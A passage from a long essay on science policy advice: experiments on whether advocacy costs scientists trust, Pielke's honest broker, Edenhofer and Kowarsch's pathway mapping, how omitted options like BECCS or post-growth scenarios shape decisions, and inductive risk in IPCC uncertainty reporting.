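| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

The pattern was nearly the same in a second sample of 2,000 people. Willingness to read an opinion piece by the scientist fell much as credibility did.

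Neutral scientists did better on average, mostly because of how people reacted to scientists from the other side. Democrats trusted a Democratic scientist about as much as a neutral one, and Republicans slightly preferred a moderate Republican. A scientist who stays neutral therefore loses little or no trust among allies and keeps much more among opponents. The large penalty for strongly Republican scientists is harder to interpret because different tweets represented each leaning, and some of the gap between 39% and 11% may reflect what those tweets said.

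Staying out of party politics doesn't guarantee that people will see a scientist as neutral. In a further experiment, Alabrese and colleagues had economists share research on a politically charged topic, sometimes without any sign of party loyalty. Republicans found even these economists less credible when the research didn't fit Republican views.

Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, had earlier tested reactions to an even more cautious scientist. In late 2015, 808 American adults read part of a newspaper article in which Dr Wilson, here also presented as an expert on public health, described the risks of marijuana, climate change, flu or severe weather but proposed no solutions. The topic alone sometimes changed what readers thought of his politics and credibility. Liberals, for instance, adjusted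 their view of his politics most when he warned about marijuana, a risk that worries conservatives more. This gives some support to Pielke's claim that a scientist can't easily remain a pure arbiter on a heated issue, although readers did not react this way consistently.

### What people say they want from scientists

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna et al., 2025) reports the largest survey of whether the public thinks scientists should advocate, with 71,922 respondents. Roughly half agreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, about a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed, and 23% disagreed. Slightly fewer, 21%, disagreed that scientists should be more involved in making policy. Support for advocacy was lower among conservative and right-leaning people and much higher among people who trusted scientists.

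The questions named no policy and no field of science, which probably helped. Cologna, Knutti and colleagues (2020) had earlier surveyed about 900 people for *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy*. In principle, 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans wanted climate scientists to advocate for specific climate policies. Naomi Oreskes, one of the researchers, reported in Scientific American that support dropped to 62% and 51% when the policy was a carbon tax. She concluded that scientists have no reason to fear engaging with the public in general, but that worries about endorsing particular policies "may not be entirely wrong".

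People can also want policy to follow science without wanting scientists in politics. *An anchor in troubled times* (Bromme, Mede et al., 2022) found that the share of Germans who thought political decisions should rest on science rose from 56% in September 2019, when the question was about climate change, to 81% in April 2020, when it was about COVID-19. Over the same period, more Germans also came to agree that "it is not up to scientists to get involved in politics". An honest broker might satisfy both wishes, but the survey didn't include that option.

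### Whether anyone has tested an honest broker

The closest attempt is by Post and Bienzeisler (2024), in *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*. They ran experiments on German disputes over closing schools during the pandemic, banning domestic flights, and shooting wolves near homes, with nearly 2,000 participants for each dispute. Every participant read a short news item about a scientist who reported a finding and drew a policy conclusion from it. Half of the items on each dispute supported one side and half the other.

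The scientist also spoke in one of two styles. The "epistocrat" treated the finding as settling the matter and told politicians to "listen to the science and close schools". The "honest broker" reported the same finding and saw good reasons to close schools, but mentioned the harm closures do and said society should discuss how to weigh those reasons against the harm.

On the topics of flights and wolves, the honest broker style raised average trust in the scientist by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Nearly all of the gain came from people who disagreed with the scientist's conclusion. Trust rose by 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations among those who disagreed fairly strongly, while people who agreed trusted the scientist about equally with either style.

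The effects were much weaker when the issue was schools. When the scientist wanted them open, the broker's style slightly increased opponents' trust in him (by 0.26 standard deviations) but slightly reduced supporters' trust (by 0.21). When he wanted them closed, it did not significantly increase opponents' trust in him, although they trusted his evidence more. Post and Bienzeisler suspect that a year of heavy news coverage had already fixed people's opinions.

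The experiment hardly supports honest brokering in Pielke's sense, because its "broker" argues for one side and never sets out a list of options. He is closer to an open issue advocate, while the epistocrat resembles a stealth advocate. The experiment is therefore good evidence mainly for Pielke's advice to keep science and politics apart when advocating.

Studies that directly compare offering a list of options with making a recommendation are hard to find, though one would be easy enough to run. One group could read a scientist's account of four ways to manage wolves, with the pros and cons of each, while another read the same scientist's case for shooting them. The researchers would need to check whether readers thought the list was fair, since a wolf conservationist and a sheep farmer might disagree about which options belong on it.

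### What an adviser can infer

A scientist who openly supports a fairly uncontroversial policy probably risks little loss of trust. The risk grows when the policy is divisive, and it looks greatest when the scientist or institution takes sides between political parties. In most of these studies, trust fell mainly among people who disagreed, so an adviser should think about who is listening before looking at the averages. Unlike a campaigner addressing sympathizers, an adviser to a parliament can't ignore a loss of trust among opponents, because they may form the next government.

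Applying these experiments to officials requires some guesswork, because the participants were mostly members of the public reacting once to a stranger on a screen, while officials may work with the same adviser for years. One recommendation might matter less to people who know the adviser well, or repeated recommendations might gradually give the adviser a reputation for taking sides.

Building trust can also conflict with persuading people. Post and Bienzeisler did not measure whether their broker changed anyone's mind about policy, and they note that the epistocrat might be more persuasive. They cite an international study of COVID-19 vaccines in which openness about drawbacks such as side effects raised trust in the authorities but made people less willing to accept the vaccine.

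Some arguments for restraint don't depend on trust. Susan Solomon, who helped lead the IPCC's 2007 report, refused to say what governments should do about its findings. Alvarez quotes her explanation: "I believe that is a societal choice." Her reason would still hold if every experiment found advocacy harmless. Credibility ratings also reflect only what an audience notices, so an undetected stealth advocate would score as well as an honest broker.

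## Drawing up the range of options

A stealth advocate can disguise advocacy in a list of options as easily as in a report of the facts, by leaving out options that might compete with the favourite. Pielke's main safeguard is to have a broad committee draw up the list, but the committee still has to decide what to include. Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on mitigation, and Kowarsch, a philosopher, propose a procedure for this in *Cartography of pathways* (2015), the published version of the paper that restates Habermas's three models. They call it the pragmatic-enlightened model and intend it for large assessments of long-term environmental problems.

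They compare researchers to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. Researchers draw several routes to several destinations and describe what travellers would meet on each, and policymakers decide where to go. Edenhofer had already used the comparison in a commentary with his colleague Jan Minx, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's press release *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*.

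### How the pragmatic-enlightened model works

The model builds on the work of the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought people should judge ideas, including moral ones, by what happens when they act on them. On this view, a policy goal is a kind of hypothesis. A government adopts the goal because it expects life to be better once the goal is met, and it can discover that this expectation was wrong.

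Researchers start by defining the problem together with the people it affects, who may know of things at stake that the researchers have missed. If people disagree about what the problem is, the assessment should present the rival descriptions with their strengths and weaknesses. For example, one group might see climate change as a shortage of clean technology, and another as a result of overconsumption.

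Researchers then identify possible means. In Edenhofer and Kowarsch's hypothetical example, governments want to keep warming below 2 °C as cheaply as possible, and the main means are carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy.

The next step, and the core of the assessment, is to trace what those means would do. The taxes and subsidies would lead the world to use more bioenergy, which comes from crops, wood and other plant matter. That is partly why they might at first seem to reach 2 °C at the lowest cost, but if farmers clear forests to grow energy crops, emissions rise and cancel some of the benefit. The policies also affect other goals. Burning less fossil fuel makes the air cleaner and energy supplies more secure, while energy crops compete with food crops and may push up food prices.

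These findings may change the goals. Food security was not among the original objectives but must now be added. Governments might look for other means or accept a higher cost. Edenhofer and Kowarsch acknowledge that governments might also revise the 2 °C limit itself.

Researchers repeat the exercise for several pathways, each a combination of goals and means, and present them side by side. One might lead to 1.5 °C of warming, another to 2 °C and another to 3.5 °C, each with its costs, climate damage and side effects. The experts have to agree that the description of each pathway is sound, but not on which pathway is best. The public then debates the pathways before politicians decide.

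Once a policy is in force, researchers check what it did and use the results in the next assessment. Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that many governments would rather not have their policies evaluated.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch's map goes further than Pielke's travel website, where the customer has already chosen a destination. Someone studying the map might learn enough about the routes to choose a different destination. Edenhofer and Kowarsch also want researchers to leave political compromises to politicians, which would rule out recommending a compromise like the Warnock committee's on embryo research.

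### Why they reject the split between ends and means

This split is the core of the decisionist model. In a longer version of the paper, Edenhofer and Kowarsch say the IPCC's 2007 report seems mainly to have followed that model, because it explored ways of cutting emissions without recommending how far to cut them.

Their main objection is that the two jobs depend on each other. A government can't sensibly settle on 2 °C before it knows whether the means of reaching it would make food unaffordable, so it can't finish its part before the researchers begin theirs. They also argue that the researchers' part involves value judgements. Calling a carbon tax "efficient" requires a judgement about which costs count, and words such as "risk", "vulnerability" and "development" evaluate as well as describe. Research confined to means also can't help governments with one of the hardest questions they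 face, which is whether 2 °C is a good limit.

A decisionist could reply that the bioenergy example only shows that politicians should reconsider their goals after hearing about side effects. Politicians would still choose all the ends and researchers would still supply the facts, but in several rounds. This reasonably answers the first objection, but it works less well for the search for side effects, because researchers study what bioenergy does to food prices only if they already think food prices matter. The list of possible effects is endless, so researchers have to choose which to measure, and their choice influences which goals politicians consider. This is a good reason to consult the people affected early on, since a tenant farmer would probably ask about land rents before an energy economist did.

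The pragmatic-enlightened model doesn't remove researchers' values either, and the philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown doubt that researchers can leave all the value judgements to politicians. Edenhofer and Kowarsch make the more modest claim that presenting several pathways, and stating their disputed assumptions, is less prescriptive than presenting one.

### How a missing option changes the decision

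The list of options can still decide the outcome. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote Schattschneider, the political scientist whose view of democracy Pielke adopts, as saying that the "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power".

A coastal town wants to reduce deaths from flooding over the coming decades. Its adviser finds three options. The official who will decide is willing to spend up to $15m for each death avoided, so their best option is the one with the lowest total cost, counting each expected death as $15m.

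| Option | Cost | Expected deaths | Cost plus $15m per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | $0 | 10 | $150m |
| Warning system | $20m | 4 | $80m |
| Sea wall | $110m | 1 | $125m |

The official picks the warning system. If the adviser leaves it off the list, the same official compares $150m with $125m and builds the wall.

Other officials may put a different value on avoiding a death, and comparing each option with the next most expensive one gives the values at which their choice changes. The warning system costs $20m more than no new measure and avoids six deaths, or $3.3m per death. The wall costs $90m more than the warning system and avoids three more deaths, or $30m per death. With all three options on the list, an official who values each death avoided at less than $3.3m does nothing, one who values it at between $3.3m and $30m picks the warning system, and one who values it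 at more than $30m builds the wall.

Without the warning system, officials can only choose between the wall and no new measure. The wall costs $110m and avoids nine deaths, or $12.2m per death avoided. Officials who value avoiding a death at between $3.3m and $12.2m now do nothing, and six more people die than if they had chosen the warning system. Those who value it at between $12.2m and $30m build the wall and spend an extra $90m to avoid three more deaths, which is more than they think it is worth.

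The shorter list contains no false figure and no recommendation. An official could check every line without finding a mistake, and would have to know about warning systems already to notice that the list omits them.

Adding an option can also distort the choice if the option depends on an optimistic guess. Suppose the adviser adds a floating barrier that would cost $25m and leave one expected death, although nobody has built one that large. The official in the table would put its total at only $40m and choose it by a wide margin. If the barrier then fails in the first big storm, the town has spent the money and has no warning system.

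### Bioenergy in the pathways to 2 °C

Something similar may have happened in the IPCC's reports with a technology called bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Plants take carbon dioxide from the air as they grow, a power station burns them, and equipment captures the carbon dioxide and pumps it underground. If everything works, each cycle reduces the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

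BECCS entered the reports through integrated assessment models, computer models that link the economy, energy use and land use to a simple model of the climate. The models that matter most for the IPCC take a climate target and calculate the cheapest way to meet it.

*The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) describes how one pathway was included in the range of options. At a meeting in September 2007, experts discussed a small set of pathways for climate researchers to share. Each would have a different radiative forcing in 2100, a measure of how strongly greenhouse gases and other factors are heating the planet. For the lowest pathway, the experts had to choose between 2.9 and 2.6 watts per square metre. Only one modelling group had produced a 2.6 pathway, and it depended on an enormous expansion of bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which nobody had tried at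 close to that scale.

Some people doubted that the 2.6 pathway was technically feasible, including the researchers who had produced it. But Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others argued that leaving it out would be "policy prescriptive", because it would keep governments from considering that future. The pathway went into the set after a special committee examined its assumptions, logic and calculations, and four modelling scenarios reproduced the result. All four gave BECCS a central role.

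Meinshausen and Hare had a point, as the flood example shows, but the 2.6 pathway also resembled the floating barrier. The committee's tests could show that the calculations were sound and repeatable, but not that countries would give up the land or that anyone would pay for the carbon storage. Agreement among four models is also weak evidence when they all rely on the assumption in doubt.

According to Beck and Mahony, the pathway made the 2 °C target look achievable and so informed the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which governments promised to hold warming "well below 2 °C". BECCS then became a serious topic in climate policy. Their history makes this influence plausible but doesn't show what governments would have agreed to without the pathway.

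The models favour carbon removal partly because of how they treat time. A target for 2100 allows the world to exceed the limit temporarily, which modellers call overshoot. The models also discount future costs. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $300 spent in 60 years counts as about $16 today, so removing a tonne of carbon dioxide for $300 then is cheaper in the model than avoiding a tonne for $100 now. Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues (2026), who build these models or work closely with them, point out in their review *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures* that lower discount rates lead to earlier cuts and less reliance on removal. The choice of rate depends partly on how much people today owe to later generations, so it involves a value judgement that readers of the finished pathway may never see.

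Beck and Oomen (2021) argue in *Imagining the corridor of climate mitigation* that the IPCC, which calls itself a mapmaker, has also been a "corridor maker". In their view, it narrowed the range of futures that people discuss by settling on a limited set of pathways that looked technically feasible and cheap.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch cite some of the same work as a partial success for their model. They praise a 2011 IPCC report for comparing disputed accounts of bioenergy's future, and the 2014 mitigation report for exploring several levels of ambition. They can be right about that range even if Beck and her colleagues are also right to complain that almost every pathway to the more ambitious goals relies on carbon removal. Beck and Mahony found only a few pathways to 2 °C with little or no removal, all of them much more expensive. An honest broker would still present those pathways and their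 costs, since some governments might prefer to pay much more now than to risk relying on BECCS.

### Pathways without economic growth

A more recent dispute is about the assumption, in every standard pathway, that the world economy will grow. Climate researchers share five storylines, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, about how population, education, cities and income might develop until 2100. The storylines differ a great deal, but El Skaf (2025), in *Post-Growth and the Lack of Diversity in the Scenario Framework*, points out that the economy grows in all five, including the one that describes a gradual shift towards sustainability, with less inequality and less wasteful consumption. Modelling teams share a set of income projections for each storyline, so any scenario consistent with one of the storylines includes growth too.

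This assumption helps explain the popularity of BECCS. Emissions have historically risen with the size of the economy, so a pathway with both growth and a strict climate target has to remove carbon dioxide later or cut emissions very quickly while output keeps rising. Post-growth researchers propose that rich countries stop pursuing growth instead. El Skaf argues that the standard framework treats a disputed value as settled when it excludes this option, contrary to the IPCC's promise of neutrality. He wants post-growth pathways added to the framework before their plausibility is assessed, because researchers can't properly assess scenarios that nobody has built.

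Several modellers agree with at least part of this criticism. Pachauri and colleagues write that the assumption of continuous growth often goes unchallenged. *Solving science conundrums in the climate-nature-equity polycrisis with integrated transformative scenarios* (Pereira, Gibson and colleagues, May 2026) maps 197 models of the environment and the economy and says that the more radical post-growth policies remain underrepresented in modelling.

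Some researchers have started to fill the gap. *Policy mixes for sustainable development pathways* (Dombrowsky, Iacobuţă and colleagues, 2024) examines three pathways that aim for both the Paris climate target and the United Nations' development goals. Markets and green growth drive one, governments lead another, and the third, "Resilient Communities", is post-growth. Readers can therefore compare three ways of reaching similar goals, much as Edenhofer and Kowarsch recommend.

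Making the comparison fair is harder. *Principles for a post-growth scenario of ambitious mitigation* explains that the usual models still assume people maximize their own benefit in markets and society looks for the cheapest solution. Some studies represent post-growth simply by feeding falling incomes into such a model. The result may look like a long recession, which is not what supporters of post-growth have in mind.

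The argument for including the 2.6 pathway also applies to a pathway without growth in rich countries, though one could object that almost every government wants growth and that such a pathway would waste space in a report written for governments. If it is prescriptive to leave out a future with huge bioenergy plantations, it is hard to see why leaving out one without growth in rich countries would be neutral. Including the pathway wouldn't amount to recommending it. A fair account would have to explain how a country without growth would pay for pensions and public debt, and many readers might reject the idea for that reason.

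### Choosing what to leave out

No list of options can include everything. Ten policies that a government can either adopt or reject make 1,024 possible packages, even without different tax rates or starting dates. Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept that assessments have to narrow the range because time and money are limited. Critics can therefore always find a missing option, but an omission alone doesn't prove bias.

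A better test is whether the missing option would have changed anyone's choice. No official in the flood example would choose a second sea wall that costs more than the first and saves fewer lives, whatever value they put on a life, so leaving it out makes no difference. Leaving out the warning system changes the decision for everyone who values a life at between $3.3m and $30m. In real disputes, the adviser also has to consider goals that aren't in the table, such as a fishing village's wish to keep its harbour.

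The IPCC has tried to avoid this choice. Nappo's *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (2026) explains that the IPCC's mitigation group accepts scenarios from modelling teams after minimal checks, mainly that they report the basic indicators and match historical data. The group has no overall plan for the collection and no limit on how many scenarios can come from one model. The IPCC therefore doesn't have to judge whose scenarios deserve attention, which helps it look neutral. In practice, the modelling teams make the selection when they decide what to study and submit. Nappo finds that the collection lacks variety and contains too little information about what global pathways would mean for particular countries.

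Readers can also mistake the number of scenarios of one kind for evidence that such a future is likely. If 300 scenarios use BECCS and 10 don't, this may only mean that BECCS was a popular research topic. The Scenario Compass Initiative's *Guided Exploration*, an online guide to a newer collection, warns against this mistake. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (2026) partly addresses the problem with a method for giving some scenarios more weight than others when researchers calculate statistics for the whole collection. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and weighting cannot add scenarios that nobody produced.

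The two larger reforms Nappo discusses are a structured collection, with a design that researchers agree on in advance, and a "living" database. Nappo leans towards reform but warns that a more active role in selecting scenarios could expose the IPCC to political attack, because climate economics is so contentious.

A living database would at least help keep the list up to date. Even the option of doing nothing changes over time. *Energy and socioeconomic system transformation through a decade of IPCC-assessed scenarios* finds that emissions without specific climate policies were lower in the scenarios from the IPCC's sixth report than in those from its fifth, because clean technology had become cheaper and researchers expected less economic growth. An official who used the older scenarios would have overestimated the emissions that a new policy had to prevent.

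The Scenario Compass Initiative runs a database of this kind and filters it by explicit rules. According to the Asia Clean Energy Forum's *Short term Validation of Scenarios* (2026), the initiative has gathered over 1,500 scenarios, of which 162 passed its tests of feasibility, plausibility and sustainability. No pathway that limits warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot is still feasible by these standards.

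Published rules give critics something specific to dispute. The IAMC, a consortium of the research groups that build these models, publishes a justification for each rule. For example, a scenario fails if its figures for global final energy use between 2010 and 2025 differ from the historical data by more than 20%. The justification is that models need some leeway and the data are uncertain. Someone who thinks 20% is too strict can check which scenarios a looser rule would let back in.

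Other rules involve values more directly. *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways*, by Riahi, Clarke and colleagues, includes a "prudent limit" on storing carbon underground in its list for the same collection, and people may reasonably differ about how prudent to be. The Scenario Compass Initiative says openly that its sustainability test is about whether a scenario should happen, and that the test's thresholds are expert judgements, which users can replace with their own.

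With the default thresholds, the remaining 1.5 °C pathways cut emissions faster over the next 25 years, rely much less on speculative carbon removal and need big changes in how people use energy. A government that saw only the filtered list would get quite different advice from one that saw the whole collection. The defaults matter all the more because the guide's chart of benchmarks keeps using them even after a user has chosen other thresholds.

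Edenhofer and Kowarsch's own safeguard is to let policymakers and other interested groups help choose the pathways, and to make sure the selection includes politically important, disputed goals and values. This would address a problem that Pachauri and colleagues describe. Most modelling teams are in Europe, North America and Japan, so people in poorer countries have had little say in scenarios that may involve growing energy crops on their land. They want these communities to help design the scenarios rather than only comment on them at the end. Beck and Mahony want the IPCC to consider research on behaviour and social change as well as models, and to tell policymakers plainly how BECCS could affect food supplies and human rights.

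Participation introduces its own biases. A construction company has little reason to suggest a warning system instead of a sea wall, and the people who would benefit most from a warning system may not have time for meetings. Edenhofer and Kowarsch leave open how a global assessment could consult so many groups fairly.

The IPCC has begun to look for a wider range of futures for its next major report. In the IPCC's *Open letter on projected futures in the context of sustainable development*, the 19 researchers writing the relevant chapter say the report will not rely on a single scenario database. They ask colleagues for futures described in words as well as numbers, and have a separate survey for them. This should make it easier to consider ideas that the usual models represent badly. The researchers don't promise any scenario a place in the report, so they will still have to choose. Four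 of them are also among the modellers who wrote, with Pachauri, that their field takes growth for granted.

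## Reporting uncertain evidence without deciding for the reader

The adviser to the coastal town could give a firm number of expected deaths for each flood defence, but real advisers rarely have evidence that good. Even when they list the options fairly, they have to decide which uncertain findings are well supported enough to report, and many philosophers think this decision depends on values.

Their case is known as the argument from inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. The philosopher Richard Rudner published an early version in 1953. He argued that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely proves one, so they have to judge whether it is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

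### The threshold for a warning

Suppose the adviser must either warn of a dangerous flood or keep quiet, and thinks the probability of the flood is *p*. Let C_false be the loss from warning about a flood that never comes, and C_miss the loss from keeping quiet before one that does. For simplicity, assume that a correct warning and a correct silence carry no loss.

A warning then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and silence has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Warning is cheaper when *p* × C_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_false, which rearranges to:

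*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

| Cost of a missed danger compared with a false alarm | Threshold | What happens to a danger with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times as much | 0.1 | The adviser reports it |
| The same | 0.5 | The adviser leaves it out |
| One-ninth as much | 0.9 | The adviser leaves it out |

Two advisers who agree about all the evidence could therefore write different reports. Even an adviser who never thinks about the harm from errors implicitly weighs false alarms against missed dangers, because any rule for what to leave out implies some threshold. An adviser who mentions a possible flood only when it is at least 90% likely acts as though a false alarm were nine times as bad as a missed flood.

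Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, revived the argument in 2000 and applied it to the whole course of an investigation. Her main example is dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. If scientists conclude that dioxins are highly carcinogenic, governments will regulate them tightly and some useful businesses will close. If scientists wrongly reject that conclusion, people will remain exposed to something harmful.

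Gregor Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) lists some of the choices Douglas describes. Researchers have to set a level of statistical significance, interpret ambiguous data, and choose between two models of what small doses do. One model assumes that doses below a certain level are harmless, and the other extends the risk in a straight line down to the smallest dose. The straight-line model makes a false alarm more likely, while the first model makes scientists more likely to miss a real danger.

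Rudner concluded that scientists can't avoid value judgements. Betz replies that they could roll a die whenever the evidence didn't settle a question, and it isn't obvious what values that would commit them to. Douglas's version of the argument is harder to answer because it is about responsibility. Scientists, like everyone else, have to consider the foreseeable harm their mistakes might do, and a toxicologist who rolled a die over a cancer risk would be reckless. In his review of the debate, *For Values in Science*, Matthew Brown calls her version "the argument to beat". Her argument applies only where scientists can foresee that an error would have practical consequences, so it covers much of toxicology but perhaps little of the study of distant galaxies.

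### Letting the reader set the threshold

An honest broker can reply, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey did in 1956, that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it. The town's adviser would write that the flood has a probability of 0.3. That estimate would serve both an official who thinks a missed flood is nine times worse than a false alarm, and would therefore act, and one who thinks they are equally bad, and would not.

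Often nobody can justify a single probability, but Betz shows that an adviser can still give a range, run several models and report all the results, or say that an outcome is possible given current knowledge. The adviser can also make conditional statements, such as "if we accept this rate of error, we find that dioxins cause cancer". Betz says scientists should keep weakening a claim until it is as well supported as the facts that officials already rely on, such as that coal burns or that plutonium is toxic. In the extreme case, they would say that they have no idea what a policy would do.

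Betz defends this approach on democratic grounds. If experts build their own values into their findings, a few unelected people help choose society's goals. He adds that scientists still interpret the evidence rather than hand officials raw data, but they include the uncertainty so that officials can decide how much risk to take.

His model is the IPCC's 2010 guidance to its authors, which describes six states of knowledge and suggests what kind of statement suits each. The sample statements below are invented.

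| State of knowledge | A statement it might support |
|---|---|
| The process is poorly understood or impossible to measure | "We don't know how this ice sheet will respond." |
| Scientists know the direction of a change but not its size | "The sea will rise, but we can't say how far." |
| They know the order of magnitude | "The rise will be tens of centimetres." |
| They can give a range | "The rise will be between 20 and 70 cm." |
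| They can give a probability | "There is a 70% chance of a rise between 30 and 60 cm." |
| They can give a full probability distribution | A curve showing the chance of every possible rise |

Under the IPCC guidance, authors who can't agree on a probability should move up the table and make a vaguer statement they can all support. Betz argues only that the guidance shows how scientists can match their claims to their knowledge, not that IPCC reports always follow it.

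### Judgements the adviser can't pass on

Rudner anticipated Jeffrey's reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the claim that the probability is 0.3, which could also be wrong. Douglas adds that when scientists treat this further uncertainty as too small to matter, they are making a moral judgement that an error would do little harm.

How much the choice of model matters depends on the readers' thresholds for acting. Suppose a cautious official acts if the probability of a flood is above 0.1, and another acts only if it is above 0.5. If two reasonable models give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, the choice between them changes neither official's decision. If the models give 0.05 and 0.3, the choice determines whether the cautious official acts. The adviser can avoid making that choice by reporting both figures, as Betz recommends. To refute Betz completely,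 Douglas would have to show that every hedged claim carries a serious risk of error, but the claim that two models disagree carries almost none.

Havstad and Brown raised a more troublesome objection in 2017, which Brown summarizes in his review. Before anyone calculates a final probability, researchers have made many decisions about data, instruments and models, any of which might be mistaken. These decisions are too numerous and complicated to pass on to policymakers. Researchers also cannot combine all the risks into one figure, because although the uncertainties may add up, the possible harms are of different kinds. A doubtful tide gauge might lead to a wall that is too low in one town and to unfair insurance premiums in another.

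In the economics of climate change, an early choice can go unnoticed. To estimate the harm done by a ton of carbon dioxide, economists use a "damage function", a formula that converts degrees of warming into economic losses. *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank, 2017) says they chose the usual formulas mainly because these are easy to work with and make losses grow faster than temperature. The data come from small temperature changes, which are a poor guide to what 6 °C of warming would do. Frank quotes an estimate that the chance of passing 6 °C is about 3% if greenhouse gases stabilize at the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and 11% at 700.

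A US government group used one of these models to estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2010, and one result was $42.90. When the economist Simon Dietz ran the same model with far more weight on catastrophic losses, his average estimates for a similar scenario were $224 and $378. He also used lower discount rates, so the added weight on catastrophic losses doesn't explain the whole difference. But an official who saw only the $42.90 estimate could not tell how much it depended on assumptions about catastrophic losses.

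Betz could say that this is a practical problem, since he sees value-free advice as an ideal that scientists should approach as closely as time and money allow. But someone still has to pick the few assumptions worth testing from the hundreds in a large model. It would be odd to do so without considering which errors might hurt people, which involves a value judgment.

The Cambridge philosopher Stephen John replied to Betz's use of the IPCC. A hedged claim such as "this is possible given what we know" depends on what counts as known. The IPCC gives little room to studies that haven't been through peer review, but its 2007 report relied on one such source and made an embarrassing error about the melting of Himalayan glaciers. A stricter rule might have prevented that error but could also exclude a sound early warning from engineers or local officials. Whoever chooses the rule has to decide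 which kind of mistake is worse before anyone hedges a claim.

John also questions Betz's standard of proof "beyond reasonable doubt", a phrase that comes from the law. Jurors who think the evidence meets it return a guilty verdict without hedging. Most people would defend that standard on moral grounds, because convicting an innocent person is so terrible.

*Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* (John, 2015) argues that scientists who address the public should keep their own values out of what they say, though its reasons are not purely scientific. One way to understand this position is to separate the choice of a rule from its application. Society might have moral reasons for wanting scientists to use the same high standard of evidence for everyone, just as it has moral reasons for the standard of proof in criminal trials. Scientists would then apply the standard without asking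 whom each finding helps. This would protect readers from an adviser's personal values, but it would also make the adviser slow to mention a danger with a probability of 0.3.

Hedging can also make advice less useful, and the safest statements are often the least useful. Wikman Svahn, in a presentation on the IPCC's sea-level projections, lists some statements the IPCC's authors could have made about the rise by 2100. They could have expressed high confidence that it would be less than 80 metres, called it virtually certain to be less than 10 metres, or called it very likely, with medium confidence, to be less than 2 metres. The first statement is extremely safe but would not help anyone designing a harbour. To choose among them, an author needs some idea of what readers will use the number for and how much a mistake would harm them.

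Mathias Frisch argues in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets* that hedging can break scientists' duty not to pass the buck, which requires them to give their judgement when policymakers need it and they are able to provide it. Frisch is right about the 80-metre forecast, but this duty doesn't require scientists to drop every hedge. *To hedge or not to hedge*, a recent defence of hedging, starts from the idea that governments should justify their policies by standards the public shares. It supports hedging when the plain claim would depend on standards of evaluation that many people reject. This fits Pielke's distinction quite well. If a tornado is approaching an auditorium, a forecaster can simply tell the people inside to "get to the basement", but people who disagree about the cost of regulation might reasonably want to see the probability.

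Jeffrey's reply is still good advice about the last step, reporting the result. An adviser who reports a probability of 0.3 leaves officials a decision that "there is no proven danger" would have taken from them. But the reply doesn't prove that advice can be free of values, because the adviser still chooses what to study, which assumptions to test and how vague to be. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, concludes somewhat more mildly that the argument from inductive risk is a powerful criticism of value-free science but not a complete refutation. David Frank, in *Making Uncertainties Explicit*, thinks Jeffrey's ideal is achievable in fields where the methods themselves add little uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate the result, but he doesn't think climate science is one of them.

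For *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, Gundersen interviewed some IPCC authors and found that they supported the value-free ideal. But they also believed that scientists have moral responsibilities and should produce something policymakers can use, and Gundersen thinks these beliefs are hard to reconcile with the ideal.

### The ice missing from the 2007 projections

In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise 18 to 59 cm by 2100. The range accounted for seawater expanding as it warms, glaciers melting outside the polar regions, and the slow response of the ice sheets. It left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would start to flow into the sea much faster.

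Scientists had seen this happen on a smaller scale. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, a floating sheet of ice beside the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within about five weeks. The shelf had been holding back the glaciers behind it, and they sped up once it was gone. The ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce the collapse or the shelf's support for the glaciers. This was a serious gap because West Antarctica has enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres.

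Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, and three colleagues criticized the omission in a *Science* article that Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* quotes at length. They worried mainly that policymakers would focus on the published numbers and forget the caveats. The new range was narrower than the one in the IPCC's previous report and had a lower upper limit, so the uncertainty appeared to have shrunk just as observations were showing how little the models could explain. The IPCC could have used other methods, including systematic surveys of expert opinion.

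The IPCC stated the limits of its range. Wikman Svahn quotes its warning that it was not giving "a best estimate or an upper bound for sea level rise". In another volume of the same assessment, the IPCC (2007) had medium confidence that 1–4 °C of warming would melt part of the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly the West Antarctic one, over centuries to millennia, adding 4–6 metres or more to sea level. According to Skeptical Science's *How the IPCC is more likely to underestimate the climate response*, Susan Solomon and colleagues defended the report in 2008 by pointing out that its authors had openly said they could not agree on how much fast ice loss might contribute.

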